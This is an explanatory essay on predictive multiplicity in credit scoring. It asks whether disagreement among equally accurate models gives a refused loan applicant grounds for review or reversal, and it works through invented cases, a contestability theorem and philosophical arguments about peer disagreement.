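# Whether an automated decision can be reversed because the model behind it is uncertain

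## How a model refuses a loan, and what it means for the model to be uncertain

Credit scoring is the use of a statistical model to predict whether someone who applies for a loan will repay it. Banks use such models extensively, and employers, judges and hospitals use similar ones for their own decisions. A lender can usually train several models on the same data that are equally accurate but disagree about particular applicants. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) asked why a person must accept a refusal from one model when an equally accurate one would have recommended the loan. Some scholars conclude that the lender should reverse the refusal. Others think the lender should only review it, or that the disagreement changes nothing. Who is right depends a good deal on what the disagreement is evidence of, which is easier to see after looking at how a refusal happens.

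### From past loans to a refusal

The lender is the decision-maker, the organisation that uses the model and answers for the decision, and the applicant is the decision subject. The lender starts with records of past borrowers, each listing some features of the person (income, debts, payment history, time in the current job) and what happened to the loan. FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from a US bank regulator's manual for its examiners whose text dates from 2007, describes the traditional method. The modeller gathers a sample, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, and looks for the features that best separate good from bad. The modeller then assigns points to each possible value of those features, and an applicant's points add up to a score. A neural network does the same job with more complex arithmetic. In either case,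 the modeller fits the model to recorded outcomes and tests it on records held back from the fitting.

A score on its own only ranks people. It is most useful after calibration, which converts scores into actual rates of default or repayment. The result is a forecast, the probability the model gives for one person. A forecast of 0.54 means that, if the model is right, 54 out of 100 people with the same recorded features would repay.

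The lender still needs a threshold, the forecast above which it approves. The FDIC describes banks setting this cut-off by comparing the revenue from approving more people with the losses those people bring. The arithmetic is short. Suppose a lender gains 3 on a loan that the borrower repays, loses 7 on a default, and neither gains nor loses by refusing. If the probability of repayment is p, the expected result of lending is

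3p − 7(1 − p) = 10p − 7

which is positive only when p is above 0.70. For any gain G and loss L, the threshold is L / (G + L). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version, which also allows for costs attached to refusing. The number is a business choice as much as a statistical one. A lender that earned 6 on each good loan would break even at 7/13, just under 0.54, and would approve people whom the first lender turns away.

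With a threshold of 0.70, the lender knowingly refuses many people who would probably have repaid. Of 100 applicants whose true probability of repaying is 0.69, about 69 would repay, but the lender would still lose money by lending to all 100. Elkan notes that, more generally, it can be rational to act as if one outcome were true even when the other is more probable.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways a refusal can be wrong. It can misjudge the outcome, because the applicant would have repaid. It can also misjudge the probability, because the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the recorded features, is above the lender's threshold while the model's forecast is below it. The paper calls the decision that follows from the true probability and the threshold "epistemically correct", or, more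 plainly, "warranted". If the threshold is above 0.60, refusing someone whose true probability is 0.60 is warranted, even if that person would have repaid in full. This approach holds the lender to its own threshold, and whether that threshold is just is a separate question.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a close call

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the standard distinction between two kinds of uncertainty with a coin and a Swahili word. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the true probability is known. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still can't predict how it will land. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more of either could reduce it. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the matter.

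Lending involves both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric part comes from events after signing, such as a job loss or an accident, that no model can predict from an application form. The epistemic part is uncertainty about whether the forecast itself is right. A lender can be confident that about 70 percent of similar borrowers repay if it has seen 20,000 of them, but not if it has seen only 20. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace epistemic uncertainty to two sources. The modeller may have chosen the wrong type of model, such as a straight line for a curved relationship, or may have too little data to find the best model of the chosen type.

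Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on how the problem is described. If the lender adds a feature, such as the end date of an applicant's job contract, some of what looked like chance becomes something the lender can know. Scholars also disagree about how to classify the error that comes from using too simple a type of model. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that one school counts this error as aleatoric and another does not. For loan decisions, the sensible convention is to hold the recorded features fixed and count any gap between the forecast and the true probability given those features as epistemic.

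Closeness to the threshold measures neither epistemic nor aleatoric uncertainty. If the lender knew that an applicant's probability was exactly 0.69, there would be no epistemic uncertainty, and the refusal would be warranted, though only narrowly. A forecast of 0.54 is far from the threshold, but it may rest on so little evidence that the true probability could easily be 0.80. Aleatoric uncertainty is highest at a probability of 0.50, wherever the lender sets the threshold.

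At one point, Freiesleben and colleagues note that models split over a person either when all the forecasts cluster around the threshold or when the forecasts spread widely. They label the first case high aleatoric uncertainty and the second high epistemic uncertainty. The first label works if the threshold is near 0.50. If the threshold is 0.95, however, the people clustered around it are nearly sure to repay, so there is little aleatoric uncertainty left. Models can still fall on both sides of the threshold because a small epistemic uncertainty straddles it. The difference between the two patterns matters, but it is a difference in how far apart the forecasts are, not in which kind of uncertainty divides the models.

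### Where equally good models come from

Each choice made in building a model can lead to a different model. Among these choices, Black and colleagues list the features, the training records, the type of model and the random numbers from which training starts. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a literature review by Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi, sorts such choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. For example, a modeller may pick a type of model for good reasons, set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) out of habit, and give no thought to the random seed the computer draws.

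A neural network begins with random internal weights, set by the seed, and training improves them step by step until the network fits the data well. Many different sets of weights fit well, and the starting weights affect which one training reaches. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied several random parts of training at once, including the order of the data, and found that the starting weights were the main source of disagreement between the trained models.

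A model's answer can also be uncertain because it depends on the sample of past cases used to train the model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regressions, a simple and very common type of model, on different random resamples of one dataset about reoffending. The models differed only in the cases drawn. All 100 gave the same answer for one person in the test data, but they split about evenly on another, so that person's answer depended on which model was picked.

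Here, models count as equally good when they perform the same task and the available evidence gives no reason to rank them. Their accuracy can differ slightly. Black and colleagues, for example, treat 97.8989 and 97.8990 percent as functionally indistinguishable. A collection of equally good models is called a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in the set produce different decisions for the same person. How often this happens depends heavily on which models the set includes.

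Models can also give different forecasts and still make the same decisions. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, construct two models that perform nearly equally well and agree on every yes-or-no answer, but one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3 percent and the other at 40 percent. Counting votes would miss this disagreement, so they also record the lowest and highest forecast that any competing model gives a person.

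### Ana and Ben

In an invented example, a lender with a threshold of 0.70 retrains its model 100 times, with new seeds and new resamples of its records, and gets 100 equally good models. Two people apply for loans. For each applicant, 60 of the models forecast below the threshold, including the one the lender deployed, so the lender refuses both.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from 40 of the models | 0.89 | 0.71 |
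| Forecast from the other 60 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Average forecast | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Vote share (fraction of the models that would approve) | 40% | 40% |
| Lender's expected result from the loan, if the 40 are right | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Lender's expected result from the loan, if the 60 are right | −1.6 | −0.4 |

Ana's and Ben's cases are identical by several common measures. Their averages and vote shares match. Their self-consistency, which Cooper and colleagues define as the chance that two models drawn at random agree about a person, is about 0.515 for both, close to the minimum of 0.5.

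Ben, however, is a close call under all 100 models. They put his chance of repaying between 0.66 and 0.71, so the lender stands to gain or lose very little whichever group of models is right. Ana is either a very good risk or a clearly bad one, depending on the model, and the lender does not know which models are right. Her forecasts span 0.35, compared with 0.05 for Ben, so the epistemic uncertainty about her is much greater.

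A vote share of 40 percent primarily reflects how the lender retrained its models, so it does not mean there was a 40 percent chance that approval was the warranted decision. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that disagreement among separately trained models can fail to track the uncertainty it is supposed to measure. Under one training regime, the disagreement shrinks to zero while real uncertainty remains. Under another, it consists of noise from the random starting values, and its size depends on a training setting. Treating vote shares as probabilities requires a further assumption about how the models relate to the truth.

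### What Ana and Ben might ask for

Both could seek recourse, which means accepting the refusal and changing their circumstances to get a better decision later. Ana might pay off a credit card and apply again. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) says a lender offers recourse when it tells the applicant why it rejected the loan and how to get one in future. One definition in the survey describes recourse as getting the desired outcome "from a fixed model", so seeking recourse in that sense does not involve challenging the model.

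Contesting a past decision means arguing that it was wrong and that the lender should change it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability by purpose, because recourse aims at a future decision and contestability at a past one, though either may need information about the other period. Evidence that rival models disagree belongs to contesting, since it may cast doubt on the forecast of 0.54 but doesn't help Ana decide which debt to pay off.

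A successful challenge can lead to a review or a reversal. In a review, the lender looks at the case again and may either approve or refuse the loan; a reversal replaces the refusal with an approval. Freiesleben and colleagues count predictive multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant reversal, which is a much stronger claim than that it warrants a review. The triggering standard is the evidence a person needs to obtain a review, and the overturning standard is the stronger evidence needed to obtain a reversal. A person can meet the first standard and fail the second, much as permission to appeal is easier to get than a successful appeal.

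The FDIC mentions that some banks already use cut-off bands, ranges of scores within which a person reviews the application. With a band from 0.65 to 0.75, a loan officer would review Ben's application, since his forecast is 0.66. Ana, at 0.54, would be refused automatically, even though the models disagree far more about her. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, design a more elaborate filter. It averages the predictions of several models, then checks how far the average is from the decision boundary and how much each model's prediction shifts when the input changes slightly. They weigh the burden of sending sound predictions to an expert against the risk of letting bad ones through. They also warn that models can agree and still be wrong, so unanimous predictions against an applicant would not prove the refusal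 right.

### The loan that was never made

Ana would most naturally argue that she would have repaid the loan. She can almost never prove this, because the lender never made the loan. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, describe the same problem in bail hearings, where a defendant held in jail cannot show that they would have appeared for trial. They define a mistake as a mismatch between a prediction and an observed outcome, and in these cases there is no outcome to observe. They conclude that one can still ask whether the decision was justified in the circumstances.

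A lender can see from its accounts when it has approved someone who defaulted, but not when it has refused someone who would have repaid. Elkan points out that a refusal produces the same cash flow whether or not the applicant would have repaid.

If Ana had received the loan and repaid it, that outcome would be consistent with a true probability of 0.89, but also with one of 0.54. Her repayment would show that the refusal misjudged the outcome, but it would be little evidence of whether the refusal was warranted. That depends on the probability, and estimating it takes the results of many similar loans.

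Lenders don't know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. In the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications and 53,367 loans with a known result. The outcome is unknown for the other 337,277 applicants, about 86 percent. Lenders try to fill this gap with reject inference, which makes assumptions about how rejected applicants would have behaved. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined a German bank's 9,780 applications, of which the bank had accepted 4,000, and found that the data could not identify what reject inference was supposed to correct. The direct remedy is to lend to some rejected applicants and see whether they repay, but the FDIC calls that cost-prohibitive and potentially detrimental.

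Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used a rare sample of loans approved at random to compare testing a model on accepted customers with testing it on the whole range of applicants. They found the test on accepted customers misleading. Accepted customers are the ones who looked safest, so a model tested only on them appears better than it is. If Ana's lender found its 100 models "equally good" by comparing them on borrowers it had accepted, it learned only that they perform equally well on those borrowers. The models could still differ a great deal in how well they predict whether the people it usually refuses would repay.

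The lender's ordinary business may not close the gap either. Young gives a simple case where all the training data come from one group, but a hidden fact determines the outcome only in another. No amount of data from the first group reduces the uncertainty about the second, while a single observation from the second removes it. A lender that never lends to people like Ana is in a similar position. It can add a million more accepted borrowers to its records and still not know whether 0.89 or 0.54 is closer to the truth.

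## The case for reversing the decision

If Ana's lender had deployed one of the 40 models that favour her, she would have the loan. Black and colleagues ask why, then, she must accept the refusal.

The traditional answer is that the lender chose the most accurate model. That is a good reason if one model is more accurate than the rest, which Black and colleagues think people have generally assumed. If 100 models tie for most accurate, accuracy explains why the lender picked from those 100 but not why it picked this one. The actual cause may be a random seed, which has nothing to do with whether Ana repays her debts. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, calls the choice of a single model "effectively arbitrary" for this reason. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) also says that decisions that depend on such a choice are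 difficult to justify on substantive grounds.

Black and colleagues point to a study of 500,000 American credit files, in which 29 percent of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale had taken this gap as a sign of arbitrary scoring. If the bureaus have similar information, the same aim and similar accuracy, much of the gap is probably due to predictive multiplicity.

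However, if the complaint needs only one rival model, every refused applicant could make it, including those with almost no chance of repaying. In a footnote, Black and colleagues observe that, in theory, there is always an equally accurate model that would reverse a given person's decision. For example, changing the deployed model's answer for one applicant would barely affect its accuracy over a million applicants. A lender that accepted every such complaint would approve everyone.

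Black and colleagues want developers to write down what they require of a model besides accuracy, defend those requirements, and then either combine the qualifying models or choose among them by a deliberate method. They don't call for decisions to be reversed, and a lender could do everything they ask and still refuse Ana. The argument for giving her the loan comes from Freiesleben and colleagues.

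### Holding the lender to its own rules

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the principles of the organisation that made it. They call these principles "ethical", but mean only maxims the organisation commits to, whether or not anyone else approves of them. A bank's maxim is to lend to people who will repay, subject to the risk of error that its threshold allows.

The argument for this approach is practical. Most disputes over automated decisions never reach a court, so the person affected has to persuade the organisation, which will find it hard to dismiss an argument built on its own rules. If Ana could show that her true probability of repaying is above 0.70, the lender would have no principled reason to keep refusing her.

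They then rank the things a person might show, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

| What Ana might show | Name | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| She would have repaid | Normative contestability | Overlooked evidence |
| Her true probability is above the threshold | Epistemic contestability | Wrong data; predictive multiplicity |
| The model decides wrongly about someone similar to her | Somewhere contestability | Counterfactual explanations; Anchors |
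| The model's forecast is off for someone similar to her | Somewhere inaccuracy | LIME |

Only the top two rows are about Ana's own case. Nearly every model is wrong about someone, so the bottom two rows don't settle whether the lender should change its decision about her.

### Why explaining the model is not enough

The methods in the bottom two rows are the standard tools for explaining what a model does. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in a person's features that would have changed the decision. LIME fits a linear model to the complex model's outputs for inputs similar to the person's, to estimate whether each feature raises or lowers the forecast. Anchors looks for a few conditions that almost always lead to the same decision, whatever the other features are.

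Many scholars have hoped that such explanations would help people contest decisions, because an explanation can clash with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues produced such a clash with a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. Their model, a decision tree grown without limit, refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It was right about only 68 percent of the test cases. Approving everyone would have done slightly better, since 70 percent of the borrowers in the data were good risks. The example shows that such clashes can happen, but not how often they happen with models that lenders use.

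We can't conclude that the applicant should have had the loan, because the refusal of 1,344 may have been correct and the approval of 1,382 wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use a toy example, slightly adjusted here, to prove that this is possible.

Each person has one feature, x, between 0 and 1, and their true probability of repaying is x. The threshold is 0.50. The model forecasts 2x for people below 0.50 and 2 − 2x for everyone else.

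The model forecasts 0.40 for someone at 0.20 and refuses them. A counterfactual explanation would show that it approves people at 0.26, where its forecast is 0.52. The model's mistake is approving the person at 0.26, whose true probability is far below the threshold, so correcting it would mean refusing both people.

LIME has the same problem. For someone at 0.60, it would correctly show that the forecast falls as x rises, even though the true probability rises. Yet the model approves this person and everyone within 0.10 of them, and all these approvals are justified.

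These results concern accuracy, but an explanation can do more when someone objects to the reason for a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the example of a job applicant who learns that the model would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white candidate. That may be enough to demand a new decision, even if the model predicts job performance well. Nothing like this has happened to Ana, so she needs evidence about her own probability of repaying.

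### Wrong data and overlooked evidence

In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the record is wrong because of a clerical error, a faulty formula or old data. Freiesleben and colleagues give a short proof that someone like Aisha has a claim to reversal. The proof assumes that the bank's model makes the warranted decision whenever it has the right features. If Aisha proves her true features and the model approves her with them, the refusal was unwarranted.

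The assumption is strong, since no real model is always right. But the bank can't easily deny it, because doing so would cast doubt on the model it uses for everyone else. Wrong data is therefore an unusually good ground for reversal. The mistake is specific, and the bank can correct the record, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

Finding the mistake can be harder. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. For errors like Aisha's, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* offers the simpler remedy of having the bank show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct.

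A lender's facts may also be accurate but incomplete. The same paper gives the example of a hospital model that puts Yaojun at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to leave patients with too much iron. The model might be right about 95 percent of people, but he has a specific reason to think he is among the other 5 percent. Ana would be in a similar position if she had just signed a permanent job contract and the application form had no box for it.

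Freiesleben and colleagues defend reversal in such cases with the Principle of Total Evidence, which they take from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. It holds that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a theorem that if the forecasts equal the true probabilities, decisions based on more features should produce, on average, no more mismatches with the actual outcomes than decisions based on fewer.

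The proof works for a threshold of 0.50 but can fail for others. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 0.75 probability of repaying, given their recorded features. A lender with a threshold of 0.70 approves everyone, and 25 default. Now suppose further evidence puts 50 of them at 0.68 and 50 at 0.82. The lender refuses the first 50, of whom 34 would have repaid, and approves the others, of whom 9 default. It now makes 43 mistakes instead of 25, but its expected profit rises from 50 to 60, if it gains 3 on each repaid loan and loses 7 on each default as before. The principle therefore still holds, provided each mistake is weighted by its cost, as it already is in the lender's threshold.

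Using new evidence is also difficult in practice, because the lender seldom has a model that includes it. Ana would have to argue that her contract raises her probability enough to matter. She would also choose what to submit, so the lender could reasonably wonder what she had left out. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the two sides to negotiate.

### What a split among the models proves

Aisha can point to a wrong number and Yaojun to a missing diagnosis, but Ana may have no such error to point to. Her lender could have every fact right and still have 40 models that would approve her and 60 that would not.

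Freiesleben and colleagues' main theorem concerns this situation. Suppose the lender's training process could have produced many models, and the lender deploys one at random. Then, for any applicant,

probability that the model's decision is unwarranted ≥ the smaller of the two vote shares

where the two shares are the fraction of models that would approve and the fraction that would refuse. The proof takes two lines:

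- If refusal is warranted, every approving model is wrong, so the probability of error equals the share that approve.
- If approval is warranted, every refusing model is wrong, so the probability of error equals the share that refuse.

One of these must be true, and in either case the probability of error is at least the smaller share. For Ana, the shares are 0.40 and 0.60, so a randomly drawn model has at least a 0.40 probability of being wrong about her.

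The theorem requires that the lender has recorded Ana's features correctly. It also treats the deployed model as a random draw, so it doesn't apply if the lender has good reason to think its model is better than the others. It requires little else. Nobody has to know Ana's true probability, and the models don't have to be independent of one another or even good.

The lender has to estimate the shares from a sample of models, and when the sample is small, the estimate of the smaller share tends to be too low. Suppose half of all possible models would approve someone and the lender trains only three. There is a one-in-four chance that all three agree, which makes the estimate zero. Otherwise the estimate is one third. The average estimate is one quarter, half the true share.

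Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that decision-makers should tell people how the models split in their case, and they say European data-protection law arguably already gives people a right to this information. The theorem improves on the bare complaint that some rival model exists, because it puts a number on the disagreement. An applicant whom 40 out of 100 models would approve has a better complaint than one whom only one in a million would approve.

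### From 0.40 to a reversal

The theorem doesn't get Freiesleben and colleagues as far as reversal.

The smaller of two shares that add up to one is at most one half, so even a 50/50 split can't show that the lender's process is more likely to be wrong about Ana than right. The actual probability of error might be higher than the bound. For Ana, it would be 0.60 if approval were warranted, but she can't assume that, because it is what she is trying to establish.

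A more serious problem is that the 0.40 describes the process that produced the model, while Ana is contesting a single refusal. If refusal is warranted, the process errs 40 percent of the time, but all of those errors are approvals, so her refusal is correct. If approval is warranted, her refusal is wrong. In either case, 0.40 is not the chance that her refusal was a mistake.

The bound is also the same whichever way the decision went. If the lender had deployed one of the 40 approving models, Ana would have her loan, and the probability of error would still be at least 0.40. If that were enough to reverse a refusal, it would also be enough to revoke an approval, so a lender that applied the rule consistently would always reverse its model's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid this result because only people with unfavourable decisions contest them. But that gives no reason to think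 the refusals are wrong more often than the approvals.

To find the chance that Ana's refusal was wrong, one needs a starting estimate of whether approval is warranted and an assumption about how well the models' votes track the truth. The assumption matters enormously. Start from even odds, and suppose each model has a 55 percent chance of being right about Ana, independently of the others. The vote is 60 to 40, a margin of 20, so the odds in favour of refusal are

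(0.55 / 0.45)²⁰ ≈ 55 to 1

and the chance that the refusal was wrong is a little under 2 percent. This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an old result about majority votes, and *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives its classical assumptions as independent advisers who are equally accurate and better than chance.

Ana's 100 models are far from independent, because the lender trained them all on its own records. If they shared their errors so completely that all 100 gave no more evidence than one, the chance that the refusal was wrong would be 45 percent. If the lender's records were misleading about people like her, so that the models were usually wrong about them, a vote against her would be evidence in her favour. The 60 to 40 split is compatible with all of these possibilities.

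*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found that models gave more consistent predictions on cases where expected accuracy was higher. A split vote among models is therefore a reasonable sign that a case is hard. This is a good argument for reviewing the decision, but a much weaker one for reversing it.

Agreement among models can also be misleading, because the models may share the same error. In an appendix, Black and colleagues separate two sources of error. Variance is the difference between a particular model and the majority vote of all the models, while bias is the difference between that majority vote and the best possible decision. Predictive multiplicity is closely tied to variance, but measuring it can leave bias undetected.

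A third hypothetical applicant, Carla, has a true probability of 0.85. The lender has few records of people like her, and all 100 models forecast 0.60. The smaller vote share is zero, so the theorem does not help her, even though every model is wrong about her. Training the models to agree would not help her either. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives a method for bringing models into near agreement but does not claim that the resulting forecasts are correct. A lender that reversed refusals whenever its models split would reverse Ana's refusal but not Carla's, even though Carla has the stronger case.

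### If the lender has no reason to prefer its model

Instead of trying to calculate the chance of error, Ana could argue that the lender has no reason to think its model is better than the 40 that would approve her, so it can't justifiably be confident that it was right to refuse her.

Philosophers have developed this argument in detail for disagreements between people. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) defends the equal weight view. On this view, if two people with the same evidence consider each other equally good at judging it but reach opposite conclusions, each should think the other just as likely to be right. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) defends a similar attitude on the grounds that people respond imperfectly to incomplete evidence and that being rational includes allowing for this.

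Elga's main argument is about two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them believes, each time they disagree, that she is 70 percent likely to be right. After many disagreements, she will be very confident that she is the better judge, although she has only compared her friend's answers with her own. Elga calls this absurd, which seems right.

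The argument fits lending well because lenders don't learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. A lender could refuse 1,000 people like Ana, assume each time that the dissenting models were mistaken, and conclude that its own model had an excellent record, without a single repaid or defaulted loan to support that conclusion.

The equal weight view allows people to favour their own side if they have a reason independent of the dispute. Elga asks how likely you would have thought you were to be right if you had known the circumstances before working through the question. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and it is hot, you may trust your own answer more than your friend's. The lender might have a suitable reason if its model had done better than the others on earlier applicants with short credit histories like Ana's. The model's forecast for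 Ana would not count, since that forecast is in dispute.

If the lender has no such reason, what should it believe? Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, a review of a collection of essays, explains that the equal weight view gives different advice for different kinds of belief. For a yes-or-no belief, it advises suspending judgement. On the question of whether Ana's refusal was warranted, the lender should then answer neither yes nor no. This is the best version of the case for reversal that I can find in

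 the literature, because it needs no probability that the refusal was wrong. It needs only the lender's inability to say that the refusal was right.

However, the advice for differing degrees of belief is to average them. The lender's models produce forecasts, and the average forecast for Ana is 0.68. A lender that follows this advice would refuse her, because 0.68 is below its own threshold of 0.70.

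Ana can fairly object that her average, like her vote share, depends on how the lender happened to retrain its models. If 46 models rather than 40 had scored her at 0.89, her average would be just above 0.70 and she would get the loan. Ben's average would cross the threshold only if more than 80 of his 100 models approved him. His averaged result is therefore fairly secure, while hers mostly reflects an accident of training. This makes suspending judgement much more plausible for Ana than for Ben, although their vote shares are identical.

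The models did not assess Ana independently, which limits what the size of the majority can show. Elga accepts that the view of 99 peers should swamp your own if each has assessed the question independently, and a vote of 60 to 40 would count heavily against Ana on that basis. *Change My View?* (2026) summarises a relevant objection from Thomas Kelly, a critic of the equal weight view. If you already have the evidence behind a peer's judgement, treating the judgement as further evidence could count the same evidence twice. A lender that retrains its model 100 times on the same records has learned no new facts about who repays, so the count gives little support to either the lender or Ana.

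Kelly himself thinks a person should weigh the original evidence along with the disagreement, so someone who has read the evidence well can sometimes keep their conclusion. This is little help to the lender, because its only reading of the evidence is the conflicting outputs of its models.

The equal weight view has a problem, however, which Elga calls spinelessness. If thoughtful people disagree about nearly everything, the view seems to require suspending judgement about nearly everything. Elga replies that people rarely count their opponents as peers on controversial questions, because they think those opponents are wrong about many related questions too. A lender can't use this reply for models it has tested and found equally good. If it had to suspend judgement whenever one model's output differed from the others, it would do so for many applicants, including some whose prospects are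 plainly poor. The lender needs a threshold for how much disagreement requires suspending judgement, and the philosophy of peer disagreement doesn't supply one.

### Who should bear the doubt

Even if the lender suspends judgement about Ana, it must still either lend to her or refuse, so it needs a default rule for cases that its models don't settle. Its current default is refusal, because it approves only people whose forecast is above the threshold. For Ana to win, the default would have to be approval, and neither the theorem nor the equal weight view provides that.

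One possible argument rests on the burden of proof. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, a person who contests a decision has to detect the error, while developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is reliable enough to use. Ana's complaint combines the two, because she is contesting her own refusal on the ground that the lender can't justify relying on this model for her. If the lender has to prove that point, doubt about the model counts against the lender. But failing to prove it gives the lender a reason to stop using the model for people like Ana, perhaps by passing her application to a loan officer, who might also refuse her.

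Another argument is that the lender controls the evidence, since Ana can't train rival models on the lender's records. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that both sides want a correct decision, and they leave open who should provide the evidence when the two sides' interests conflict. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that an explanation is of little use to people who can't test it, and proposes a right to run the system with changed inputs. In Stewart's survey of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, people with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, compared with 1 of 11 for people without access. Stewart coded the cases alone and says the gap is almost certainly due to selection effects, so these figures can't show that access helps people succeed.

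Still, if a lender refuses to reveal how its other models would have decided, it seems reasonable to presume that the answer would help the applicant. That would give lenders a reason to disclose. But once Ana's lender has disclosed all 100 forecasts, the presumption no longer applies, and the forecasts still conflict.

Whether doubt favours the person also depends on the kind of decision. Freiesleben and colleagues use cheating detection as an example alongside lending. Suppose a school accuses a student because of a model's forecast, and equally good models disagree about whether the student cheated. If the school punishes only students it has good reason to think guilty, it should drop the charge under its existing rule, because it can't punish someone while suspending judgement about their guilt. In lending, doubt counts against the applicant, because the lender's rule requires a positive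 finding before it approves a loan.

One could object that the lender's rule is unfair to Ana because the 0.70 threshold reflects the lender's gains and losses but not what she loses if she is wrongly refused. A legislature might decide that her losses should count. But that would replace the lender's rule, and Freiesleben and colleagues' argument assumes that decision-makers should be held to the rules they already have.

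The most promising argument within those rules is that the lender would learn something by lending to people like Ana. Suppose it made 50 such loans. If the borrowers' true probability of repaying is 0.89, about 44 or 45 would repay, and the lender could expect to gain 95. If it is 0.54, about 27 would repay, and the lender could expect to lose 80. These results are so far apart that the lender would almost certainly learn which group of models was right, and it could use the answer for every similar applicant afterwards. The same experiment would be nearly useless for people like Ben, because about 35 or 36 repayments would be hard to tell from 33.

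A lender might find the experiment worthwhile on commercial grounds alone if it expects many more applicants like Ana, but not if it expects only a few. It could run the experiment with any 50 people who resemble her, so the argument gives it a reason to make some of these loans but doesn't give Ana a claim to one.

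## The case that nobody is entitled to the more favourable model

If the lender's 100 models really are equally good, the 40 that would approve Ana are no better than the 60 that would refuse her, and nobody has a reason to insist on any one of them. Ana can ask why the lender used one of the 60, but the lender could equally ask an approved applicant why he should keep a loan that most of its other models would have refused.

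The legal scholar Pauline Kim makes a version of this argument for a different purpose in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She asks whether developers who change a model to reduce bias against Black applicants thereby discriminate against white ones. A white applicant who loses out might say that the original model would have selected him. Kim replies that there is no correct model to serve as a baseline, because developers have to make many choices, starting with what counts as a default (one missed payment, two or a dozen), and different choices favour different people. Individuals therefore can't necessarily claim that the change disrupted an entitlement or a settled expectation.

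Black and colleagues restate the point more broadly, saying that nobody is entitled to have a particular model chosen over an equally accurate one. This version applies to Ana, and they accept it, but they still think accuracy alone can't justify refusing her.

Kim also says that there is no "true" prediction for any individual. This is right when the prediction depends on a choice, such as how to define a default. If one lender counts a default after one missed payment and another after three, they are forecasting different events, and neither is mistaken. But Ana's 100 models all forecast the same event, so there is a true probability that each model can estimate correctly or incorrectly. Ana may therefore have a claim to the warranted decision, if she can show which decision that is, even if she has no claim to a particular model.

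Kim allows an exception for people who relied on an announced rule. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because nearly everyone due for promotion was white. The US Supreme Court sided with the firefighters who had passed. Kim reads the decision as protecting people who had spent time and money preparing for the exam after the city told them it would count. On her reading, they would have had no such complaint if the city had changed the exam beforehand. By the same reasoning, a lender that told Ana she was pre-approved, then retrained its model and refused her, might owe her the loan. But her claim would be based on the lender's promise, not on the other models' votes.

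Kim does think that equally good models create duties towards groups. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, which she co-wrote with Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), calls for a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models.

### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman concluded in a 2022 article about what they call algorithmic leviathans that a single arbitrary decision does not by itself wrong the person it affects.

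Creel and Hellman reach this conclusion by asking what "arbitrary" could mean. It might mean unpredictable, but applicants don't generally have a right to predict what a lender will do. It might mean unconstrained by rules, but a model is a set of rules. The most plausible meaning, they think, is that the decision serves the lender's own aims badly. A lender wants to make money, and a poor model loses it money. But an applicant who complains of this is claiming that the lender owes her a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman find that claim odd, and it does seem odd, since a shop that stocks the wrong goods loses sales but doesn't wrong the customers who would have bought the right ones.

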